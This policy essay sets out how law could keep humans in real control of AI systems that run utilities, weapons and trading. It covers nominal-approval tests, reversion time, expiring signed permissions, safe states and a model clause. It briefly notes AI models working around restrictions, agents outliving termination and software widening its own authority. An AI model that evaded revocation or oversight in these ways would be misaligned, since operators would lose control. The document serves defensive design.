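A European court has decided that a recommendation can count as a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. It told OQ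 her score but would not disclose how it had weighted her data, which it considered a trade secret.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency could treat its score as mere preparation and avoid the rules on automated decisions. The lender, for its part, could not explain a score if it didn't know how it was calculated.

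The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

The ruling doesn't apply to most weapons or infrastructure. The GDPR protects individuals against decisions about them, so it doesn't cover opening a circuit breaker, and it excludes national security. But lawmakers could borrow the ruling's reasoning, or that of the EU trading rule that disregards a trader's final click, and treat a program as the decision-maker if operators almost always follow its plans.

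It is hard to prove how much influence the program has. The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw on it "strongly". A lender could add a second factor with very little weight, or tell staff to overturn a few refusals each month, and then claim that the score was only one consideration. A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the program may also just mean that the advice is good. If a program is right 99 per cent of the time, a careful reviewer will accept about 99 per cent of its recommendations.

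A regulator could test how much an AI system's advice influences decisions, regardless of whether the advice is accurate. It could show two groups of analysts the same recorded drone footage, telling one group that the software had labelled a lorry hostile and the other that it had labelled the lorry civilian. If 90 per cent of the first group approved a strike and only 20 per cent of the second did, the label would account for the 70-percentage-point difference, because the footage was identical.

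### Tests for nominal approval

A person's approval is nominal if they lack the time, information, skill or freedom to refuse. Lawmakers can test for this in several ways, but an organisation that wants to comply only on paper can evade each test.

A House bill would require confirmation from a non-AI source for AI-generated targets, and the IDF had a similar rule about human sources. The IDF relaxed its rule when it wanted more targets, which is a good reason to put such a rule in a statute that commanders can't change. The confirming source also has to be independent of the AI. According to the *Post*, reports to senior Israeli commanders did not indicate which findings came from algorithms, and a former official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew. An analyst could then confirm an AI prediction with a summary that came from the same AI. To prevent this, every piece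 of intelligence would need a label that records its origin.

**Minimum review time.** A reviewer can meet the minimum by opening ten recommendations at once and waiting. In the example above, a two-minute minimum would require 33 hours of work a day, or five reviewers. If the system's log shows 1,000 approvals in a day with only two reviewers on duty, someone has broken the rule, even if the timer on each recommendation shows two minutes. Inspectors should compare the total review time with the hours that staff worked.

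**Staffing floors.** California's SB 1011 would have required utilities to employ enough reviewers so that approval did not become a formality, but it set no ratio. A utility could easily meet a fixed number with trainees, or with supervisors who spend most of the day on other work. That number would also become too low if the software started producing recommendations faster. A better rule would limit each qualified reviewer to, say, 100 recommendations a shift, which leaves almost five minutes for each. Recommendations above the limit would have to wait, giving the organisation a reason to filter out weak ones before review.

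**Recorded reasons.** Reviewers who must explain their approvals can paste in the same sentence every time or let software write it. Even honest reasons may be unreliable. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots were likely to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there, so a reviewer could sincerely cite evidence that never appeared on the screen. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it, although those who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. A log of what the reviewer opened is more trustworthy than the reviewer's stated reasons. For a sample of cases, the system could also hide its recommendation until the reviewer had recorded a judgment, as Horowitz and Kahn did in their experiment.

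**Rates of disagreement.** A regulator might become suspicious if reviewers almost never reject anything, but a required rejection rate would be the easiest of these tests to cheat. Reviewers who rejected 50 of the 1,000 recommendations at random would meet a 5 per cent target and catch only two or three of the 50 mistakes.

A more informative test would be to plant recommendations that the regulator knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 20 out of 100, the true rate would probably lie between about 12 and 28 per cent, which is precise enough to show that most mistakes get through. The organisation shouldn't choose the planted mistakes, because it could pick obvious ones. The mistakes should resemble the system's real failures, and the system must block any that a reviewer approves. For weapons, running the whole test on recorded cases would be safer.

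Planting mistakes is the best of these tests because it measures whether the reviewer can stop a bad decision. The other tests measure conditions that help reviewers do so, such as having enough time, and are still useful for finding out why reviewers fail.

### The case for good advice

People often make better decisions with AI advice, so none of this justifies banning it. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. The unaided students did better only on the events where the aid failed, although the abstract of the 1999 paper states that they did better without giving that qualification.

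Skitka's figures also allow a rough estimate of how reliable an aid has to be. On the 88 events where the aid worked, students who had it were right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for those without it. On the 12 events where it failed, the figures were 47 and 99 per cent. If these rates stayed the same, the aid would do more good than harm as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. The real threshold may be higher, because on six events the aid gave wrong instructions, which students without it never received, and those students seem to have got full marks on them.

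This calculation weights every event equally. An aid that improved hundreds of routine decisions but misled an operator about when to open a dam's gates could do more harm than good.

Rejecting good advice can also kill people. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, believed it was hostile. A ban on automated identification would have removed the only correct identification the crew had.

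The law could instead require the regulator to treat a system as if it acted alone when its reviewers failed the test with planted mistakes. The owner would then have to set operating limits suited to that status. For example, a utility whose operators approved almost every wrong switching plan could keep using the program, but only on lines whose loss would not cut off a hospital or more than a few hundred homes. To use it more widely, the utility would have to show that its operators could catch the program's mistakes.

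## When dependence makes AI hard to remove

A utility whose operators accept almost every recommendation from an AI system still has the right to switch it off, but after a few years the utility may be unable to use that right because the people who ran the service by hand have retired or forgotten how. Even the Pentagon allowed up to six months to remove Anthropic's models. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, a town that runs out of water after switching off its pump software has control of the software but not of its water supply.

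### Reversion time

Reversion time is how long an operator needs to start running a service without the AI system after withdrawing the system's authority. Withdrawal is practical only if the reversion time is shorter than the time the service can safely run with nobody in charge.

Suppose an AI system runs a water company's pumps, and the company has six hours of stored supply. If the company switches the system off, it needs ten hours to call in staff, send them to the pumping stations and start the pumps by hand, so the town would have no water for four hours. The law may let the company withdraw the AI's authority at any moment, but a sensible manager would do so only if the AI was doing something worse than leaving the town without water for that long.

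Six hours is also the best case, because it assumes full tanks. After the morning peak they may be half full, which leaves three hours. Rationing that cut use by 40 per cent would make six hours of supply last ten.

A company can drift into this position through decisions that each make sense. Suppose it once had 12 hours of storage and could staff its pumps within three hours. Software that predicts demand well then lets it close an old reservoir, leaving six hours of storage. It also stops replacing operators who leave and removes hand controls that cost money to maintain. Because of its dependence on the software, returning to manual operation now takes longer, and the company has less time to do it.

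Manual equipment can greatly shorten an outage. In December 2015, hackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. A distributor with no hand controls, or no engineers who knew the substations, would have had to repair its computers first.

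### Skill without the machine

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without the software.

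That is a fall of about a fifth, but the software may not have caused all of it. The centres were examining almost twice as many patients by then, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more people from waiting lists. Even with the software on, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than their unaided rate before it arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. If a change in patients or workload lowered both rates, the loss of skill was smaller than six percentage points. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American specialists, adds that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find.

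*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and found no lasting loss of skill. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of patients before using the AI and in 30.0 per cent after they stopped using it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), from a single centre in Japan, also found no decline in unaided detection over three years. Pedersen's team suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped.

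This is more reassuring for hospitals than for water companies. The last phase of the Norwegian study covered 1,521 colonoscopies, so a poor first week would barely show in the average. But a company with six hours of water needs its staff to do well on the first day.

Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they have to take over a moving machine when its automation fails. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 Boeing 747 pilots. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, although few practised without any automation. But when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one finished without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after an abandoned landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. When the researchers made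 the airspeed indicators fail, all 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off.

None of the pilots had recently practised with the beacons, and the study had no comparison group that flew without automation. Still, the pilots could mostly handle the controls but had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Casner's team cite a 1971 experiment that found the same pattern after only four months without flying. Hand controls at a water company's pumping stations are likewise little use if nobody can work out which pumps to start.

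Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. People may also not notice that their skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a test in which airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled, yet flew every manoeuvre below the standard for an American airline licence. A company therefore can't find out its reversion time by asking its staff.

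### Many users, one supplier

Microsoft 365 office software failed for 23 hours and 50 minutes on 12 and 13 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). The failure affected police departments, schools, governments and AI companies, as Haranas (2026) reports in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*. It was not a failure of an AI control system, and officials had no evidence linking it to the 12,462 flight cancellations on 13 November. But if the water company's pump software ran on a service that failed for as long, the company's six hours of supply would run out almost 18 hours before the service returned, and only manual operation could end the shortage sooner.

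When companies share a supplier, it can be harder for them to remove an AI system they no longer want. Suppose 20 water companies use the same model, and each plans to replace it in an emergency with 30 engineers from the same contractor, which employs 100. Any one company's plan would work on its own, but if a regulator found a dangerous flaw in the model and told all 20 to switch it off, they would need 600 engineers. The regulator would probably have to let most of them keep using it.

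### Drills, crews and equipment

The most direct remedy is to switch the AI off regularly and measure how long staff take to get the service running steadily without it. Sharma and Pursiainen also call for substantial investment in simulator training, exercises and operator experience.

Montana's original bill would have required a test every year, which is often enough to check a plan but not to keep people in practice. If a company has six shift crews and holds one drill a year, each crew gets a turn every six years. Four drills a year for each crew would mean 24 in total, so most would have to be in a simulator. A few should use the real pumps on an ordinary working day, because a drill at night with full tanks tests only the easiest case.

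Airlines show how an organisation can discourage this kind of practice without meaning to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines, 30 per cent of which admitted knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Respondents said many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying with passengers aboard, and that pilots avoid it because monitoring software may flag their deviations. Utility staff would probably avoid drills too if managers punished them for performing badly. A regulator needs to know how long each drill took but does not need to identify the staff who were slow.

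Lawmakers could also require a minimum number of staff. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1011 (McNerney)* (2026) analyses an April version of the bill, under which AI could not displace employees whom gas and electricity companies needed for safe, affordable and reliable service. The state regulator expected to spend about $1.4 million a year on the standards and their enforcement. But the bill's explicit staffing test covered only people who review the AI's output. Reviewing switching plans on a screen is a different job from running a substation by hand, so a minimum meant to keep a return to manual operation possible should count only people who have recently done the manual work in a drill.

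Standby crews are expensive. Filling one post day and night takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness. If the water company needed three more operators on duty at all times to bring its reversion time below six hours, it would have to hire 15. At £60,000 each, they would cost £900,000 a year, or £4.50 for each of 200,000 households. Paying trained staff to stay on call nearby would cost less. Building another four hours of storage might also cost less, but it would only just close the gap, and only when the tanks were full.

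An equipment floor would require the company to keep hand-operated valves, local control panels and printed plans of the network. Staff would need to use them in drills, since a valve left unused for ten years may seize.

### Exit plans and substitutes

Drills prepare a company for hours or days without its AI, but permanently replacing a supplier can take months and needs an exit plan. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have such a plan for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must identify alternatives, work out how to move their data and operations, and test the plan. Their contracts must oblige the supplier to continue the service during a transition period. Before signing, a firm must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace.

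Under DORA, EU regulators designate the suppliers that matter most to finance and oversee them directly, but the law does not limit how many firms can rely on one supplier. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Oversight may make failures rarer, but it doesn't give a bank another supplier to use during one. The transition period helps a firm that leaves a supplier because of price or poor service, but a firm that leaves because the model has become dangerous can't safely keep using it for another six months.

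A similar law for utilities would need to set a maximum reversion time for each service, whereas DORA lets firms set their own recovery targets. For functions that no crew could take over, such as correcting grid frequency, the fallback could be the fixed automation that the AI replaced, as long as engineers keep it connected and run the grid on it for a few hours each month. The grid would be less efficient during those hours.

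A second AI model might perform better than fixed automation, but it could fail together with the first, because two products with different names may use the same underlying model or cloud provider. The Microsoft failure, for example, affected OpenAI as a customer, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI's models stopped working. A utility should find out which services its main system and its substitute both need.

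### Caps on one model's share

Grid operators already plan for the sudden loss of their largest power station by holding enough reserve to replace it. A regulator could likewise bar any single AI model from controlling more supply than the reserve can replace. On a 50 GW grid with 2 GW of reserve, each model could control at most 4 per cent of supply, so automating the whole grid would take at least 25 different models. Suppliers are unlikely to offer 25 good ones, and the regulator would have to test them all.

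The cap could be much looser if power stations hold their last setting when the model stops. The grid would then lose the model's corrections but keep its power. With a cap of one third, the other two thirds of the stations could keep making corrections while engineers replaced the model.

A cap would also make a mass withdrawal easier. If no more than three of the 20 water companies could use the same model, removing it would take at most 90 engineers, and the contractor has 100. But the companies would need seven models between them, and some would have to accept a worse one.

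### When manual capacity does more harm than good

Critics can object that a company pays for standby capacity every year and may never use it. Estimates of outage costs don't settle whether the expense is worthwhile. Haranas cites an average cost of $1.85 million an hour for serious business outages, a figure from New Relic, which sells monitoring software. In an Uptime Institute survey, only 57 per cent of operators put the total cost of their latest major outage above $100,000.

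Manual operation may also be less safe. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation regulator, credits automation with substantially improving flight safety. It encourages manual practice but advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots should do it on commercial flights. In medicine, Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. At those rates, a clinic that switched the AI off for 100 patients a year to keep its doctors in practice would find adenomas in about eight fewer of them. Experts might also find fewer without AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI helped doctors at every level in an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, although the experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing measurable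 from it.

Drills can also cause accidents. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps after a loss of electricity. But the reactor's design and the operators' decision to disable safety systems made the test far more dangerous.

Whether drills on live equipment are worth the risk depends mostly on how often a company will have to remove its AI. Suppose each hour of manual operation adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, and the company practises for 24 hours a year. The drills then add a risk of about 0.24 per cent a year. Suppose also that they reduce the chance of a serious accident during a real removal from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. If the company has to remove the AI once in 20 years, the drills prevent a risk of 2 per cent a year, far more than they add. If it has to do so once in 500 years, they prevent only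 0.08 per cent a year and do more harm than good. The drills break even at about one removal every 170 years.

A good safety record can lead a company to underestimate how often it will have to remove an AI system. It may have to withdraw even a reliable system because of a cyberattack, a court order, the supplier's bankruptcy or a flaw that another user discovers. Simulator drills also avoid most of the risk, so the objection applies mainly to frequent practice on live equipment.

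Some companies will still have good reason to give up manual operation. A regulator could allow this if the company first showed, in a live test, that a substitute could take over before the service failed. The test should come before the company scraps its old equipment and lets its operators go, because hiring and training a new crew could take years.

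## What a revocable human authorisation would contain

A water company with trained crews and working hand valves has the means to take back control of its pumps from an AI system. But if its only record of the system's authority is a contract to "optimise pumping", staff can't tell who may stop the software, which valves it may move, or what the pumps should do once it stops. They would have to settle all of this during an emergency.

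A usable authorisation has seven elements: a competent person, a covered function, operating limits, an expiry, the information the person needs, a way to revoke permission, and a safe state. Existing laws and bills contain only some of these. Montana's deleted clause required an off switch and a return to human control. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), requires that overseers be able to make a system "come to a halt in a safe state". Neither provision makes permission expire if nobody acts.

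### The person, the task and the limits

The person who authorises a task should be a named individual on duty, with the skill to judge the task and the freedom to refuse it. When a shift ends, authority should pass to the next operator only if that operator accepts it, and should lapse otherwise. Some functions may need approval from two people. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose that certain kinds of attack go ahead only if a commander and a legal officer each approve through separate systems.

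The authorised function has to be narrow. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with software that acts inside people's online accounts, recommends making permission specific enough that allowing one task does not allow another. At a dam, "move gates 3 and 4" is specific enough, but "manage the reservoir" could cover almost anything.

Operating limits must be more explicit than a manager's instructions to an employee. As *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out, organisations rely on professional judgment and career concerns to keep employees within bounds, and software has neither. The limits also need fixed definitions. If an army allows a drone to attack "military vehicles" and the drone's software decides what counts as one, the software can widen its own authority without breaking any rule.

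*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives a simple formal model of such limits. A human sets a ceiling, B, on what the system may do. The system's active authority can shrink at any time, and can grow if there is evidence to support it, but at every moment it is

active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means that only actions in both sets are allowed. An operator might let a battery controller start at 50 MW, with a ceiling of 200 MW, and move up to 100 MW after a good month. The software could propose 250 MW, but it could not go above 200 MW without a new human authorisation.

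The same model lists the changes that can be made to the system without suspending the permission. Any other change suspends it, even if the system still operates within its limits. A utility could list a new display but not retraining, because a retrained system may no longer behave like the one the operator approved.

Actions that are each reasonable can add up to harm. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Every refusal has a good reason, but by the end of the week most have fallen on students who needed supervision. Pump software could similarly save power by lowering the pressure for a few hours each night, always in the same hilltop district. A rule that no district may lose pressure more than two nights a week would prevent this, whereas a limit on each pressure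 change would not.

The person also needs to know what they are approving. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) cites a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before releasing an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's range and explosive power, whether civilians may be present, whether staff could deactivate the weapon at once, and whether the enemy could take over its software. A dam operator would need an equivalent list covering the system's test results, its known failures, the current water level and who is downstream.

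### Approving an action, a mission or a period

Scholars disagree about how close to the event a person must make the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the two main positions on weapons. Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures when they plan a mission keep enough control, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself.

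Approving each action separately lets a person decide using the most recent information, and it suits rare and serious steps. An operator who moves a dam's gates four times a day can study each movement. Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing every step of continuous work defeats the purpose of delegating it.

Under mission approval, a person sets the purpose and limits once, and the authority ends with the task. A grid operator might let software reroute supply around one damaged substation until engineers repair it. Conditions can change while the approval stays the same, a danger that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls "authorization decay". It warns that a command valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. Baum and colleagues would therefore include triggers that send a decision back to a human, such as an unfamiliar situation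 or unusually high stakes. The rerouting software might have to request approval whenever two sensors disagree.

These requests can arrive faster than the operator can review them. Blycha and colleagues would cap the rate at which a group of AI agents may ask for decisions and narrow the group's authority if it exceeds the cap. This is better than letting the requests queue, because a backlog pushes the operator towards approving requests without reading them.

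Standing approval covers a set period and lapses unless someone renews it. It suits functions that never finish, such as pumping water. An operator who renews it once per eight-hour shift has time to review what the software has done since the last renewal. Renewing it every five minutes would mean 96 requests a shift. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that excessive requests cause fatigue and lead people to grant broad permissions that they never revisit.

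One system may need all three kinds of approval. The pump software could run under a standing approval that lasts one shift, require mission approval to empty a main for repairs, and require individual approval for each change to the chlorine dose.

### Meaningful human control

The best-known theory of what makes control "meaningful" comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to help an injured stranger outside and still be unable to leave the house. Their behaviour doesn't respond to that reason, so they are not fully responsible for staying inside.

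Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this into two conditions for machines. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if either had been different. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

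A system can perform well in tests without tracking the right facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had only learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Regulators can look for such failures by changing one relevant fact at a time. For example, they might add a new hospital in the hilltop district to the pump software's data and check whether the software stops lowering the pressure there.

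Tracking also covers wider purposes. Baum and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that brakes correctly for every pedestrian but does not follow its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies the theory to drone swarms in disaster response, where people would control the mission's purpose and boundaries and any classification with moral weight.

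Unlike most legal proposals, the tracing condition requires the same person to have both the knowledge and the responsibility. Suppose a munition's programmers know that it confuses tractors with tanks in snow, but regard its use as the commander's business. The commander accepts responsibility but believes the munition works in all weather. The army could name a responsible officer and produce an accurate technical report without anyone meeting the condition. An authorisation can close this gap by requiring the supplier to disclose known failures to the person who signs, and requiring that person to have the training to understand them.

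Satisfying the theory's two conditions doesn't make an authorised action right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage can satisfy both while committing a war crime. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that reasons don't always favour one course of action. If a grid must cut power to one of two districts, one with many elderly residents and the other with a chemical plant, reasonable people may disagree, and there may be no single answer for the software to track. For such cases, an authorisation should specify who chooses, and they should choose before the emergency.

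Kozlovski also notes that the theory is vague about what "understanding" a system means. It could mean knowing how the system usually behaves, or having expert knowledge of how it works inside. A law should require knowledge of the system's usual behaviour, including its measured error rates and the conditions in which it fails, because nobody can fully explain how a large trained model works inside.

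### Permissions that expire

Computer scientists have used expiring permissions since at least 1989, when Gray and Cheriton proposed them in *Leases* for computers that keep copies of shared files. If a computer with such a permission crashes or loses its connection, the others don't have to reach it and can simply wait for the permission to expire, which takes less time if the term is short.

The same method can govern a circuit breaker. A server sends the AI system a permission, which is a short message stating the function, the limits and an expiry time, with a cryptographic signature that the AI can't forge. The breaker's own controller checks the signature and the time before it carries out any command. The server issues a new permission every second. An operator revokes the authority by telling the server to stop issuing permissions. If the link to the server fails, the last permission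 expires without anyone sending a message.

Suppose each permission lasts 30 seconds. A system that loses contact can run on for at most 30 seconds, plus the time it needs to reach its safe state. In general:

longest run-on = term + time to reach the safe state

longest link failure it is sure to survive = term − renewal interval

With a 30-second term, a drone that flies at 40 metres a second and needs 10 seconds to break off could therefore travel 1,600 metres after losing contact. With a 5-second term, it could travel only 600 metres. But the 5-second term is sure to outlast only link failures of up to 4 seconds, so a 6-second failure would end the mission. The 30-second term would outlast failures of up to 29 seconds.

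The best term depends on how often the link fails and how much harm each shutdown does. Suppose a pumping station's link fails for 6 seconds once a day and for a minute once a year. A 5-second term would cause 366 shutdowns a year, and a 30-second term would cause one. Since a pump can do little damage in an extra 25 seconds, the longer term is better. An operator has to wait for the term to run out only when the link is down. While the link works, the operator can send an explicit stop, which takes effect almost at once.

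Trading already has a version of this. *Dead man's switch* describes a service from the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken that cancels all of a customer's orders when a countdown ends. Kraken recommends a 60-second countdown that the customer's software restarts every 15 to 20 seconds, so that a long network failure cancels the orders but a brief one doesn't. With a restart every 20 seconds, no failure shorter than 40 seconds will cancel them. According to Kraken's *cancel_all_orders_after*, the countdown runs in the exchange's trading engine, so it still works if the customer's computer crashes.

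The service protects customers from network failures, and it would be too weak to control an AI system. The customer's software can switch the countdown off by setting it to zero. After a countdown ends, the protection stays off until the software asks for it again, and Kraken describes nothing that would prevent new orders in the meantime. Once a countdown ends, a legal authorisation would need to block new orders until a person restores permission.

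Automatically renewing the AI system's permission every second shows only that the link works and nobody has pressed stop. A person therefore has to approve continued operation on a slower cycle, such as once a shift, and the server should stop issuing permissions when that approval expires. Engineers should also keep the timers and signing keys where the AI system cannot access them.

### Stopping without the system's help

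AI models have sometimes worked around restrictions, so the equipment that carries out the action has to enforce a revocation, whether or not the model cooperates. Sharma and Pursiainen point to a 2024 report from ISO, the international standards body, that considers surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that use no AI. One example would be a fixed controller that opens a dam's gates only with a valid permission.

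Stopping the AI program may not cancel the commands it has already sent. Suppose at 1 p.m. the software sends the dam's control computer a schedule that opens a gate at 3 p.m. At 2 p.m. an operator shuts the program down and cancels its password. The control computer still has the schedule, so it opens the gate at 3 p.m.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why cancelling an authorisation may not stop the actions it allowed. An acknowledged cancellation proves only that one computer received the request. A program that has ended may have left tasks elsewhere, and cancelling a password may not affect work that another system has already accepted. In the paper's small set of constructed tests, a scheduled action still went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only blocked new permissions. It did not go through when the system that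 would carry it out had its own barrier.

Zhu and Wang's method gives one of three answers after a revocation: the authority has ended, it has not ended, or the evidence is insufficient. If a system doesn't reply within a time limit, the answer remains "insufficient evidence". Utilities should copy this, because a dam operator who assumes that no reply means the authority has ended may send a maintenance crew below a gate that is about to open.

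Revocation must also cover any agents the AI has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that these can keep running after someone terminates the agent that launched them. Blycha and colleagues would derive every such agent's permission from the original one, so that cancelling the original permission cancels the rest. An unauthorised copy would have no valid permission, so equipment that checks permissions would reject its commands, but equipment that doesn't check would still carry them out.

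Ending an agent's access may not end its owner's obligations if the agent makes contracts. Blycha and colleagues note that at common law, a firm that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to people who deal with the agent in good faith and don't know that its authority has ended. A company that revokes a trading agent's authority at noon might therefore have to honour a deal the agent makes at 12:01. Authorisations that expire quickly, at a time the other party can check, would limit this risk.

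### Safe states for a drone, a grid and a trading desk

A drone with a camera can usually reach a safe state by flying home or landing. An armed drone must first stop attacking, and landing could then hand its explosives to the enemy or leave them in a village. A munition that can't land might disarm itself and dive into an empty area that its operator chose before launch. In the last moments of an attack, it is too late for any of these options. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and needs three seconds to turn away, nobody can call it off in the last 900 metres. The authorisation should state this cutoff, so that the person who signs it knows when revocation stops working.

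On a power grid, switching everything off can be the most dangerous option. If one AI system controls batteries that are supplying 2 GW, stopping them all at once has the same effect as losing a large power station. Keeping the batteries at their last setting avoids that shock, but only until they run out. A battery that holds 100 megawatt-hours and supplies 200 MW is empty after half an hour. In a better safe state, the batteries first switch to a fixed rule that responds to grid frequency, and operators then reduce the batteries' output gradually while other power stations take over.

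When an AI agent's authority to trade is revoked, the trading desk should cancel its open orders and keep what it owns until a person decides what to do. Selling everything immediately could push prices down and turn a small mistake into a large loss. Cancelling orders can also cause losses. If an agent has bought £50 million of shares and loses its authority before it can sell futures to protect against a fall, a 2 per cent fall would cost the firm £1 million. To avoid this, the firm could let a simple program complete the protective trade, within a limit that a person has already approved.

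Full revocation is often more than the owner wants. Chin and colleagues count the ability to reset goals as part of control, and Blycha and colleagues would narrow a system's authority where ending it would cause serious loss. A grid operator who distrusts the battery software could lower its limit from 200 MW to 50 MW while engineers investigate. An operator with only an off switch might wait too long to use it because of the disruption it would cause.

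### When an enemy jams the link

If each drone's permission expires after five seconds unless renewed, an enemy could send a whole fleet home with one strong jammer. Armies will therefore want longer permissions, but these let a drone that has lost contact keep attacking with old information.

One solution is to have the authority for different functions expire at different times. A drone's authority to choose new targets could end five seconds after the link fails, while its authority to navigate and avoid collisions could last until it lands. The drone could still finish an attack on a target that an operator had already selected, as Senator Schiff's HALO Act would allow. Jamming would then prevent some attacks, but the army would not lose the drone.

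For longer missions without a link, the limits have to be stored on board before launch. Blycha and colleagues describe a fictional alpine rescue drone that carries its mission plan on a separate chip. The chip blocks any manoeuvre outside the plan, whether or not the link works. A revocation takes effect when contact returns, and until then the drone is authorised to act only within the plan. The design is still a proposal that has not been field-tested, and Blycha and colleagues cite a provisional patent application for the chip.

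A jammer may also disrupt satellite navigation, so a drone could leave its permitted area without detecting that it had. A timer doesn't depend on satellite navigation, but it only loosely limits where the drone can go. At 40 metres a second, a drone with 20 minutes of authority could end up 48 kilometres away. An officer who expects jamming should therefore approve less time, and consider what the drone could hit anywhere it could reach in that time.

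Nayak and colleagues account for jamming in their scoring system for human control by giving only half marks for an override that depends on a link that may fail. Adding up such scores can hide a serious weakness, though. With their illustrative weights, a system that scored 0.6 for override and full marks for everything else would total 0.88, just above 0.875, one of their example thresholds. They therefore also check each score separately. A law should likewise make every element of an authorisation compulsory, because good records don't make up for having no way to stop the system.

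### A model clause

The elements could fit into a clause like this:

1. An AI system may perform a covered function only while an authorisation is in force.
2. The authorisation must name one responsible person, the system and its version, the function, and the time of expiry. It must limit the place, the targets or equipment, the rate of action and the total effect.
3. The responsible person must be competent and free to refuse, and must have reviewed the system's test results, known failures and current surroundings.
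4. Only a person may widen the limits or extend the term. Any change to the system that the authorisation does not list suspends it.
5. The responsible person, or anyone on duty with the same authority, may revoke it at any time. Revocation ends all permissions derived from it and cancels all pending instructions.
6. Equipment that the AI system cannot alter must block any action that is outside the limits or comes after expiry, suspension or revocation.
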